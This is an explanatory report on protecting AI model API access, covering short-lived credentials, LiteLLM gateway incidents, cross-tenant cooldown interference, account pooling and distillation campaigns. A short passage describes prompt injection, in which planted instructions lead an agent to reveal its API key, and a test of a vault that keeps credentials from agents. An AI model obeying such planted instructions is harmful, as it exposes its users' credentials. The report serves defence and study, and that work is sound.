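In its instructions for programs on AWS, OpenAI suggests limiting the lifetime of identity documents to 300 seconds. A credential obtained with such a document would last at most five minutes at OpenAI and, under the default rule, up to ten minutes at Anthropic.

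Anthropic's software library starts trying to renew the credential 120 seconds before it expires and reports an error if it still has no replacement with 30 seconds left. If the exchange service fails just before a renewal is due, the program has about 90 seconds before its requests start to fail. A program with a stored key doesn't depend on an exchange service, so customers who switch accept a small new risk of outage.

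### What the providers offer

By late 2026 the largest providers all supported some form of short-lived credential. Anthropic made its credential exchange generally available for all its API endpoints on 17 June 2026 (Anthropic, *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026). OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one interface, offers a similar exchange to customers on its Business and Enterprise plans (OpenRouter, *Workload identity federation*).

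AWS's *API keys* recommends short-term Bedrock keys for production and long-term ones only for exploration. AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock* explains that a short-term key is a web address that the customer's software has signed in advance. It carries the permissions of whoever made it. A program on an AWS machine can make a new key from the identity AWS has already given it.

Google Cloud issues access credentials that last an hour by default, according to its *Token types*. It also accepts identities from AWS, Microsoft's Azure and other issuers in place of a stored service account key, according to its *Workload Identity Federation*. Azure's hosted models accept credentials from Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, and programs on Azure can use their Microsoft identities to obtain credentials from OpenAI and Anthropic.

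| Service | Lifetime of the credential | Access unless the customer narrows it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, short-term key | up to 12 hours, or the rest of the maker's session if shorter | the maker's own permissions |
| Google Cloud | 1 hour by default | permissions of the identity behind it |
| OpenAI | up to 1 hour, never beyond the identity document | everything the chosen service account may do |
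| Anthropic | 1 hour by default; the customer can choose 1 minute to 24 hours | the same as an API key for that workspace |
| OpenRouter | up to 15 minutes, never beyond the identity document | that of an existing API key named in the rule |

None of these defaults narrows what a credential can do. An Anthropic customer who replaces a stored key and changes nothing else gets the same access, renewed every hour, so the model lists and budgets of the previous section are still needed. *Bedrock's New API Keys*, from the cloud-security company Prowler, makes the same point about Bedrock, calling a short-term key made by an administrator a temporary administrator credential. That probably overstates the danger, since AWS describes the keys as a way to call Bedrock and not its other services. Within Bedrock, though, such a key could reach every model open to the administrator.

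### Binding a credential to its holder

Most of these credentials work from any machine, as API keys do, until they expire. Two standards prevent this by tying the credential to a private key that the program keeps and never sends.

The older standard uses mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, only the server proves its identity, with a certificate that links its name to a public key. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. The service that issues the credential includes a fingerprint of the client's certificate in the credential. The host then refuses any request where the fingerprint doesn't match the certificate on the connection.

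DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession) achieves the same without certificates. The program generates a pair of keys and sends the public one when it asks for a credential, and the issuer writes a fingerprint of that key into the credential. With each request, the program sends a short statement signed with the private key. The statement contains the request's method and address, the time, and a number the program has not used before. A thief who has only the credential cannot sign a new statement. A thief who also captures an old statement can reuse it only briefly and at the same address, and a host that remembers recent numbers will reject the reused statement.

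OpenAI uses part of the first method. Customers can obtain a credential by presenting a client certificate and must then present an accepted certificate with each request. According to OpenAI, however, the credential "isn't certificate-bound", because the company verifies the two separately. A copied credential is therefore useless without a certificate, but any certificate that the customer's settings accept should work, including one stolen from a different machine. Anthropic protects an earlier step, the exchange of an identity document for a credential. According to the *Tutorial* from SPIRL, a company that sells identity software, Anthropic can refuse an identity document that someone presents a second time. This stops a thief from exchanging a document that the program has already used, but it doesn't protect the credential the program received.

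Binding a credential to a private key is only as strong as the protection of that key. If the key sits in a file beside the credential, a thief will copy both. Some hardware can sign with a key but never release it. This prevents copying, but an intruder who controls the machine can still send requests from it.

### Programs that still need a stored key

Many tools accept only a static API key, and others support the exchange only on some routes. CrewAI, a platform for running AI agents, can reach Google's Vertex AI with workload identity. According to its documentation, the connection has to use Google's own software library, because calls through LiteLLM's Vertex route fail to authenticate. A company with fifty applications may find that a few cannot switch and still need keys that someone can steal.

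A more serious gap is that OpenAI does not accept exchanged credentials at its administrative endpoints, so customers still need a stored admin key, the credential with the most power over the account. Anthropic's exchange does cover its administrative interface.

A half-finished migration can also leave a company exposed. Anthropic's software libraries check for an API key before they try the exchange, so a program with an old key left in its settings silently uses that key, and the team may wrongly believe it has stopped using stored keys. Anthropic advises customers to set up the exchange alongside the key, remove the key everywhere, confirm which credential the program now uses, and only then delete the key. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a workload identity setting overrides any stored key. This is safer because a program with incomplete settings fails visibly.

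A program needs an initial proof of identity to get a short-lived credential, and on a cloud machine the platform supplies it. In an example from the identity-software company WSO2, an AI agent signs in to WSO2's server with an ID and a secret, obtains a signed document, and exchanges it for an Anthropic credential. WSO2's *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API* describes this as working without static API keys. The agent stores no Claude API key, but it still holds a long-lived secret, and anyone who copies that secret can obtain new Claude credentials for as long as it works.

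### Thieves who act within seconds

A credential stolen from a running program works until it expires, unless the owner notices and can cancel it first. The machines that took hrbrmstr's decoys tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft. At that speed, a thief would get nearly a full hour of use from a one-hour credential. In one theft in Google's report, calls ran at a rate of more than 60,000 an hour, which could be expensive for a company without a budget cap. Holder binding would help more here than a shorter lifetime, since thieves of this kind use the copied credentials on their own machines.

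People's logins remain a target even if every server stops using keys. Malware on a laptop can copy the session credential that keeps a browser signed in, and a thief can replay it to get the same access without a password or second factor. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the identity company Okta, examines one batch of stolen data that criminals posted on Telegram as a free sample on 2 August 2026. The batch held files from 5,871 infected machines, including passwords, session credentials and API keys. Okta does not show how many of these credentials gave access to AI services.

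### The FortiGuard case: a cloud key that made new credentials

On 3 September 2026, Fortinet's research group, FortiGuard Labs, published a case in which an intruder used a leaked AWS access key that never expired and had full administrator rights. The intruder created a new user in the victim's account, accepted the terms for one or more models on AWS's marketplace, and ran them at the victim's expense. Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, which reproduces FortiGuard's account, adds that such attackers typically also create a long-term Bedrock key for the new user. 三村 (2026) points out in *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」* that FortiGuard did not confirm that step in this case, or disclose the victim's name, the models or the size of the bill.

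FortiGuard recommends short-lived credentials because the attack depended on a single permanent key. Whether a credential that expires after an hour would have prevented it depends on how the key leaked, which FortiGuard did not publish. If the intruder found the key in an old file, an hourly credential would have expired long before. If malware took it from a working machine, the intruder needed only a few minutes to create the new user, whose own credentials could last indefinitely. Attackers already use temporary credentials in this way. Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches* describes intruders who turned stolen long-lived AWS keys into temporary credentials, used those to enter the web console, and also created several users with administrator rights.

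The better protection against this is to deny ordinary credentials the right to create users and keys. Since September 2025, Amazon has also let administrators restrict which services long-term keys may open, how long they last and which type of Bedrock key people may use (AWS, 2025). These controls address part of the problem, and only if the customer sets them strictly. One of AWS's example policies, labelled as allowing only short-lived keys, permits keys of up to 90 days, 180 times the maximum for a short-term key. The controls would probably not have stopped the FortiGuard intruder, who could call the models with the new user's ordinary AWS credentials and, as an administrator, could delete any policy set inside the account. The intruder could not have deleted rules that the company set above the account, for its whole organisation.

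### AI agents that never see the key

AI agents, which are models that call other software to carry out tasks, can leak credentials in new ways. A user may paste a key into the conversation, from which it passes into logs, memory and generated code. In an attack known as prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads them may follow them and reveal the key. Expiry limits how long a leaked key works, but never giving the agent the key is a more direct remedy.

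Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a product of this type made by their own company, Corvic AI. A vault stores each credential with the address of the service it opens. The agent's code names a connection, such as "GitHub", and sends a request without a credential. A trusted component outside the agent's environment adds the credential, but only if the request is going to the stored address.

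The test ran on 27 September 2026 in the isolated environment where Corvic runs agents' code. One experiment used a connection to GitHub and the other used FRED, a database of economic statistics. Kenney and colleagues wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand. Some probes looked for the credential in the program's settings, in 12 places on disk where credentials are usually stored, and in the outgoing request as the program saw it. Others tested whether the vault would attach the credential to requests sent to unrelated APIs and to three services that return whatever they receive. As a control, one probe made a real call to GitHub, because a sandbox with no network connection would also have leaked nothing.

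All 16 probes gave the expected result. The GitHub call succeeded although the program held no credential, and no other destination received one. The cloud metadata servers did not respond. This matters for workload identity because an agent that can reach the metadata server may be able to request an identity document and exchange it, as any other program on the machine could. A call to FRED, which was not one of the 16 probes, failed because the vault put the key in the request header and FRED requires it in the web address. The error leaked nothing, but it shows that a central vault can break a connection for reasons the agent cannot see or fix.

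The result is good evidence that this product kept its credentials out of the places the probes searched, but weak evidence about attacks, because the probes ran as fixed code with no attacker trying to mislead an agent. Kenney and colleagues did not test redirects, a compromised destination or many simultaneous requests, and they name a standard prompt-injection benchmark as the most useful next experiment. They also used their own judgement to score eight threats out of 25 before and after adding the vault. The score fell from 25 to 4 for a key pasted into a prompt, from 25 to 12 for prompt injection, and only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions, since an agent that cannot read a key can still use it to delete files or run up a bill.

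The same approach can work without a vault if the service accepts workload identity. Anthropic offers this for Claude when it works inside a customer's systems. The agent proves its identity with a short-lived signed document, which the customer's gateway or cloud checks. Most services don't accept such documents yet, so something else has to store the agent's keys for those services, and an attacker who breaks into that store gets all of them.

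## A gateway that holds the provider keys

Corvic AI's vault keeps an agent's credentials away from the agent's code. A gateway does the same for every company program that calls a model. Only the gateway holds the provider keys, and each application gets a virtual key instead.

If a company has fifty applications that each call four model providers with separate keys, it has 200 provider keys to store, restrict and replace. With a gateway, it has four provider keys on one server and fifty virtual keys for the applications. A thief who copies a virtual key from a laptop cannot use it at OpenAI or Anthropic. If the gateway accepts connections only from the company's own network, the thief cannot use the key from outside that network either.

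The gateway also applies one set of rules to every provider, so each key can have its own list of allowed models and a single budget across all providers. When a contractor leaves, an administrator cancels one virtual key instead of searching four providers' websites. Replacing a leaked provider key means changing one server instead of up to fifty applications, and a single log records all use in the same format. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the University of Minnesota uses the LiteLLM gateway to issue keys to teams, control their budgets and bill them for usage.

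### One request through a gateway

An application sends its request and virtual key to the gateway's address. LiteLLM accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer usually has to change only the address and the key. The gateway looks up the virtual key in its database and checks the key's limits, much as a model host does with an API key.

The model name in the request usually refers to a group of deployments, each of which is one model at one provider, together with the provider key used to call it. A group might contain the same model in two regions of Amazon's cloud and a third copy at Microsoft. The gateway excludes any deployment that the tenant is not allowed to use or that has failed in the last few seconds, and picks one of the rest. It then replaces the virtual key with that deployment's provider key, converts the request to the provider's format and forwards it.

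When the provider returns an answer, the gateway charges it to the virtual key and passes it to the user. If the provider returns an error, the gateway can try another deployment or a fallback group, often without the user noticing.

Every request passes through the gateway, so a single fault there can affect every customer. In June 2026, a routine LiteLLM upgrade stopped FutureSearch, a research-agent company, from charging its users for six and a half days, according to the company's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week*. The billing system kept checking balances but deducted nothing from them. FutureSearch had many alerts for runaway spending but none for spending that fell to zero.

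### When one guarded server is safer than many keys

A gateway can store its virtual keys as fingerprints because it only has to recognise them, but it must be able to recover the original provider keys because it has to send them. It can encrypt the provider keys, but the running program must be able to decrypt them, so an intruder who controls the program can too.

Whether this concentration makes access safer depends on how well the company guards the gateway. Suppose the company has *n* applications, each leaks its credential in a given year with probability *p*, and a leaked provider key costs *L*. Without a gateway, the expected yearly loss is *npL*. With one, a leaked virtual key costs only a fraction *v* of *L*, because it is narrower. However, an intruder takes over the gateway with probability *q* and gets access worth *nL*. The gateway reduces the expected loss if

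*npvL* + *qnL* < *npL*, that is, if *q* < *p*(1 − *v*).

If each application has a 5% chance a year of leaking its key and the virtual key's limits cut the loss by 80%, the gateway helps as long as its own chance of a break-in is below 4% a year. If the provider keys were already narrow, *v* is close to 1 and the gateway hardly reduces theft losses, though it still saves work. The number of applications cancels out of the condition, but it affects how much the company can lose at once, because a gateway break-in exposes every application's provider key. Some companies could survive fifty thefts spread over ten years but not fifty at the same time.

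No published incident gives a value for *q*. The incidents of 2026 do show several ways in.

### The poisoned LiteLLM packages

On 24 March 2026, attackers used a stolen credential to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the theft to Trivy, Aqua Security's vulnerability scanner. In late February, an intruder stole an access credential from Trivy's build system. Aqua disclosed that theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once, so the attackers may have obtained the new ones too.

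On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to put malicious code into 76 of the 77 labelled versions of a Trivy component. LiteLLM was one of many projects that ran this component when building their software. The malicious code copied LiteLLM's PyPI credential from the build machine.

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for programs that never use LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company discovered the attack. A plugin for a coding tool had installed LiteLLM on a FutureSearch machine, and a bug made the malicious file start copies of itself until the machine crashed.

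The malware collected environment variables, database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, cryptocurrency wallets and any API keys for model providers. It also used the machine's permissions to fetch secrets from AWS Secrets Manager, which stores credentials separately from the programs that use them. It encrypted all of this and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. Trend Micro also found a backdoor that checked the attackers' server every 50 minutes for more programs to run, but no confirmed case of such a program running.

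Reports differ on how long the two packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours.

| Source | Time available | End, counting from 10:39 UTC |
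|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | about 11:19 |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 11:25 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 13:11 |
| Snyk | about 3 hours | about 13:38 |

PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI blocked the packages itself. The two short figures are almost certainly wrong. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, at about 11:58, and Integrity360 dates FutureSearch's discovery to 11:48, so PyPI had no reason to block anything at 11:25. PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads, two and a half times the 46,996 that FutureSearch counted up to 11:25. The remaining 27-minute gap between PyPI's and Snyk's figures is unexplained, but it matters little for checking old build records, because LiteLLM's recommended window of 10:39 to 16:00 covers every estimate.

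In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen files. It attributed 118,829 sets of data from automated build machines to 2,488 corporate domains, according to GitGuardian (2026). Another security company, CloudSEK, listed gateway configurations and API keys for language models among the stolen items but found no evidence that anyone was trading them on criminal markets, according to CPO Magazine.

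The attack is weaker evidence against gateways than it first appears. LiteLLM is also a library that ordinary programs use to call models, and much of the stolen data came from build machines. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official gateway image were unaffected, because it pins the versions of its components. But a company that installed the gateway from PyPI that afternoon could have lost every provider key on it, a risk Trend Micro sums up as "one package, all keys". None of the reports gives the number of gateways among the victims.

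FutureSearch argues that PyPI's Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack. Under this scheme, which LiteLLM has since adopted, a project's build system publishes with a short-lived credential instead of a stored one. FutureSearch's claim is probably too strong, because the malicious scanner ran inside LiteLLM's own build system. If the scanning job had also had permission to publish, the scanner could have requested a credential itself. But it would have had to use that credential almost at once, whereas the stored one still worked up to five days after the theft.

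### A flaw in the key check itself

A second LiteLLM incident, a month later, came from a flaw in how the gateway looks up the caller's key. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 inserted whatever the caller sent as a key into the text of a database command. A caller could therefore send text that the database would run as part of the command, which is known as an injection. Since version 1.83.7, LiteLLM has sent the command and the key to the database separately, as safe programs do, so the database never runs the key.

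*CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Someone without a valid key could read the gateway's database and perhaps change it. Model lists, budgets and rate limits offered no protection, because the attacker's command ran before the gateway had decided whether to admit the caller. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run LiteLLM, learned of the flaw through its reward programme for researchers. They write in *Security Update* that the practical effect depended on whether outsiders could reach the gateway and on what its database account could read.

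LiteLLM released the fix on 19 April 2026 and published its advisory the next day. GitHub added the advisory to its global database, which feeds many automatic warning tools, on 24 April at 16:17 UTC. The first attack came 36 hours and 7 minutes later, on 26 April at 04:24, according to *CVE-2026-42208* by Sysdig's head of threat research (Clark, 2026). The Hacker News (2026) gives 26 hours, which does not match Clark's timestamps. Owners who relied on automatic warnings had a day and a half to update before the first attack, while those who followed LiteLLM's own advisories had more than five days.

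The attacker immediately targeted three database tables, which held virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's environment settings, and ignored the tables of users and teams. When the first requests failed, the attacker repeated them with the exact capitalisation that LiteLLM uses in its table names. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's public code or had help from an AI model. The attacker later tried to reach the functions that create and inspect virtual keys.

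Clark describes an attempt, not a confirmed theft, and saw nobody use a stolen key afterwards. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that attackers used the flaw to access the tables, which goes further than this evidence. Even so, the attempt shows that an informed attacker wants the keys a gateway stores. A stolen virtual key is still subject to the gateway's model list and budget, but a stolen provider key works directly at the provider, bypassing the gateway's rules and its log.

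### The hijacked gateway with access to Bedrock

Attackers can also take over a gateway without exploiting a flaw in its software. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* reproduces a July 2026 account of one such case by the security company Darktrace. The server, named LiteLLM-Proxy, ran in Amazon's cloud with permission to use Bedrock models. Its remote-login port was open to the internet, and outsiders tried to connect many times, mostly from one address. On 12 June the server downloaded a cryptocurrency miner and began mining a few minutes later.

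Darktrace could not confirm how the attacker got in and found no link to LiteLLM's published flaws. It reported no use of the server's Bedrock access. The attacker seems to have wanted computing power and may not have realised the server was a gateway. The next day, someone used a long-lived access key belonging to a different user in the same cloud account to try to run Bedrock models and create a new user. The Bedrock calls failed, and Darktrace lacked the evidence to connect the two events. One case is weak evidence of how often attackers target gateways, but it shows that a company can put its most valuable AI permissions on a server with a basic mistake in its network settings.

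### How one tenant's failures shut out another

A gateway also lets one tenant's requests affect otherwise unrelated tenants. When an account sends too many requests, the provider returns error 429. LiteLLM then stops sending requests to that deployment for a cooldown period, which is five seconds by default. It keeps one cooldown record per deployment and applies it to every tenant. This is useful when a provider really has failed, because other tenants avoid the error that the first one encountered.

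Gao and colleagues showed that the shared record can also block tenants who have done nothing wrong. They tested LiteLLM 1.99.0, released in September 2026, on their own machines, mostly with simulated providers and partly with real models running on vLLM. When a tenant hit its own rate limit, LiteLLM could treat the refusal as a failure of a deployment it had never contacted. A cooldown caused by one tenant's genuine traffic could also outlast the provider's limit. If the provider accepts requests again after 2 seconds and the cooldown lasts 15, the gateway turns everyone away for 13 seconds longer than necessary.

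In one run with a real model, Gao and colleagues sent requests directly to the model 3, 6 and 9 seconds after the first tenant had stopped. These succeeded each time, while the gateway kept refusing the second tenant's requests. The main experiment consisted of five pairs of runs, using four copies of the gateway program that shared their records. After both main deployments had recovered, the unmodified gateway diverted 54 of the second tenant's 60 total requests to a fallback.

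Diverting a request can matter more than delaying it. Some tenants require their data to stay in one region. When every permitted deployment was in cooldown, the gateway sent the request outside the region in all 20 trials with fallback on, and refused it in all 20 with fallback off. In another test, an application asked five participants to vote on each answer. When four of them were shut out, the fifth decided the result in all eight cases that had previously gone against it.

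A tenant can cause this with an ordinary valid key, without exceeding its own limit. In one test, each key allowed 15 requests a minute, while the two main deployments together allowed 12. The first tenant sent 14, and the gateway moved the second tenant to another region. A faulty program that retries requests too quickly could have the same effect, and so could a thief with a stolen virtual key, even if the key had a short model list and a small budget.

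Gao and colleagues propose two changes. The first makes the gateway mark its own refusals internally, so they never affect a deployment's record. The second stores a cooldown for error 429 only against the tenant who triggered it. Cooldowns for other errors, which usually mean a real fault, still apply to every tenant. The second change reduced diverted requests from 54 to 0.

With separate cooldowns, each tenant has to discover an exhausted limit for itself. When 64 tenants sent requests at once, the median number of requests reaching the overloaded provider rose from 15 to 209. With 16 tenants and no faults, the median response took 25.1 milliseconds instead of 19.4. Shortening the cooldown to one second also restored the second tenant, but it released the first tenant too and doubled the number of requests sent to an overloaded provider. After real faults with four tenants, the modified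 gateway served 13 of 40 requests immediately after recovery, while the original served 35 of 40. Gao and colleagues leave this problem unresolved.

The experiments show that the interference is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens in practice. Several used cooldowns of 12 to 20 seconds, and a gateway with the default setting would recover sooner each time. Gao and colleagues also reproduced the effect in Kong, another gateway, when they turned on an optional feature that takes failing servers out of use. As of their October 2026 paper, they had not reported the problem to the programs' developers.

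### What a better-guarded gateway changes

Supporters of gateways reply that the answer to these incidents is to build gateways better, not to return to scattered keys. Clark advises owners to put the gateway on an internal network, or behind a server that checks the identity of both sides. Either measure would have kept strangers from reaching the faulty key check. Restricting the remote-login port in the same way would have closed the entry route that Darktrace thought plausible.

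A gateway can also keep its provider keys in an external secret store instead of its own database. An attacker who read the database through the April flaw would have found virtual keys but no provider keys, unless the settings table also held the store's password. The March malware would still have obtained the provider keys, because it ran on the machine and called AWS Secrets Manager with the machine's permissions. Short-lived credentials have the same weakness, because an intruder on the server can request them as the gateway does.

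Pinning dependencies to fixed versions protected the official LiteLLM image in March. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and fingerprint of every package. It estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version of it.

Pinning a version and never updating it creates a different risk. In March, LiteLLM advised customers to stay on a safe version such as 1.82.6, which turned out to contain the April flaw. Customers who were still on that version a month later had a vulnerable gateway. PyPI also suggests waiting about three days before installing any new release. That delay would have avoided the March malware, which PyPI blocked within hours, and still let customers install the April fix on 22 April, four days before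 the first attack.

Having fewer dependencies also helps. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers poisoned Mistral's Python package in May 2026, but LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and does not install that package.

Once a thief has the provider keys, none of these measures helps, and only limits set at the provider still work. The owner should therefore give each provider key access to only the models the gateway needs, a spending cap and, where possible, a list of permitted addresses. If all fifty applications share one key with one cap, a thief who reaches the cap cuts them all off. Separate provider keys for each team avoid this. They also reduce interference of the kind Gao and colleagues found, if the provider counts each key's or project's limits separately and the gateway treats each as its own deployment. The company then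 has up to 200 provider keys again, but they are on one server, where a program can manage them.

Even when a gateway is well guarded, everyone behind it appears in the provider's records as one customer. Access resellers benefit from this when they run gateway programs such as new-api. Controls on the key itself cannot show the provider who is using the model.

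## Checks on the customer behind the key

An abuser can make one organisation look like thousands of customers by opening accounts under false names and dividing its requests among them. Each account has its own valid key. Limiting each key to a few models, a small budget and a lifetime of one hour does not hinder the abuser, because each key is used for only a small share of the requests.

If a host allows each account *r* requests a day, an abuser with *N* accounts can make *Nr*. At 500 requests per account, 2,000 accounts can make a million requests a day without any of them exceeding the limit. If the host halved the limit, the abuser could make up the difference with another 2,000 accounts, but honest customers who make more than 250 requests a day would have requests refused. Supporters of customer checks conclude that a host has to limit people and organisations as well as keys.

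### Projects that pool free accounts

Pooling accounts costs least when the accounts are free. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) studied open-source projects that turn the free access in a provider's own website or app into an API for other programs. It counted a project if a single route through its code obtained free inference from the provider's web application or dedicated client, offered an API of its own, and passed requests from that API to the provider and the answers back. It excluded routes that relied only on paid subscriptions, developer APIs or locally run models, so its results do not measure the abuse of paid API keys.

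The study began with 100 candidate projects found by hand on GitHub, Google, Reddit and the forum LINUX DO. Two researchers labelled 30 of them together to settle the rules, then each labelled the other 70 independently. Their decisions matched closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.919. This left 76 projects, which supplied patterns for a wider search of GitHub.

The wider search found 5,032 candidates. Screening the code for an inference API left 1,216. An AI coding agent, Codex running GPT-6 Luna, then traced requests through the code, which left 767, and a check for free access left 510. The researchers reviewed all 510 by hand and confirmed 507. They also reviewed 100 of the rejected projects and found that two belonged in the dataset. At that rate, the study would have missed about 90 of the roughly 4,500 rejected projects, though a sample of 100 is too small for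 a firm number.

The final dataset from Hou and colleagues has 513 projects, 93% of them from 2026, and 1,588 access paths, which are separate routes through a project's code to a provider's product and back. The paths lead to 64 services. On 304 paths, or 19.1%, the researchers found code that selects or rotates accounts. One project, Antigravity-Tools-LS, sends each request through the first account on its list that is active and still has allowance for the requested model. The person making the request holds only a virtual key issued by the project.

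The code shows that a project can pool accounts, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it with accounts they weren't entitled to. Most of the projects are also obscure. The median project had one star on GitHub, where users star projects they like, and the top ten had 89% of all the stars. But two of those ten are account managers, which are built to handle several accounts.

Hou and colleagues also cite evidence of actual abuse. At Kilo Code, a coding tool, attackers created thousands of accounts to claim free credits, then resold the accounts or routed other people's requests through them. The payments company Stripe suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4% of the sign-ups it analysed at AI companies. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, only 35 restricted multiple accounts or repeated claims of free allowances, and 49 restricted evading usage limits.

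### Extracting a model's outputs

Companies that want to train a model on another model's answers need those answers in bulk. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of a summary. Google recognised the campaign in real time but did not say how many accounts were involved. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, who can make them through legitimate API access.

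In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One access reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The two Alibaba counts are compatible if the traffic rose steeply in the summer, or if Anthropic traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after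 June.

The September figures are detailed enough to work out how hard each account worked.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | peak day, May to July | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | more than 400,000 | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
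| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

Zhipu's row includes only the exchanges that passed through one stage of its extraction process. If the same accounts made all of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu in that period, each account would have averaged about 1,100 a day. That is still fewer than the retailer's customer-service assistant makes. It spends $40 a day at no more than $0.021 a request, which is at least 1,900 requests. A per-account limit low enough to stop any of these campaigns would also have stopped the retailer.

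Anthropic made the accusations in all of these cases, and it uses them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI also told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies may have relied partly on the developers' own data, so their agreement with the developers is weaker support than it looks. The existence of large account pools is well supported, but the exact totals and the attribution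 to particular companies rest mainly on evidence outsiders cannot inspect.

### Making accounts expensive and linking them together

A pool of *N* accounts costs its operator about

*Nc*/*T* a day,

where *c* is the cost of creating an account and *T* is the number of days it survives before the host closes it. Suppose, with invented prices, that each of the 3,500 accounts on Alibaba's peak day cost $5 to create and lasted 30 days. The pool would cost $583 a day to maintain. If a stricter check raised the cost to $100 and the host closed each account after three days, the same pool would cost almost $117,000 a day.

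Identity verification raises *c* because an abuser has to buy or forge proof, such as an official document, that a real person or company holds each account. Anthropic can demand verification when it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Honest customers who trigger no warning never have to show a document, but an abuser can use each account until something triggers the check. In February Anthropic also strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often.

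Linking accounts shortens *T*, because the host can close a whole group after catching one member. It also lets the host give each group a single allowance. If *N* accounts are sorted into *G* groups, the abuser's total then falls from *Nr* to *Gr*, which is a 350-fold cut for 3,500 accounts in ten groups. Hosts such as OpenAI and Anthropic already apply some limits to an organisation's whole account, but the accounts in a pool appear to belong to different organisations, so the host has to discover the groups itself.

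Payment and network records supply most of the evidence. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. It also compared network addresses and the technical details attached to requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Prompts also helped, because a request for careful data analysis looks ordinary by itself but unusual when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Some of the account pools also spread their requests across outside cloud platforms, so no single host sees all the traffic. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI companies.

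Pool operators try to remove each of these links. Anthropic found that Alibaba's first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, used throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. Google Threat Intelligence Group's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a hacking group that tried to use a public script to register premium accounts and cancel them immediately. The script is advertised as able to get past the puzzles and text-message codes that hosts use to screen new users. Text-message codes are therefore a weak identity check, because a program can collect them. Google advises providers to look instead for network traffic from the programs that pool accounts.

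### Admission to particular models

A host can reserve its riskiest models for customers it has approved. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In effect, the approval adds another list to the scope check, which the customer's administrators cannot extend.

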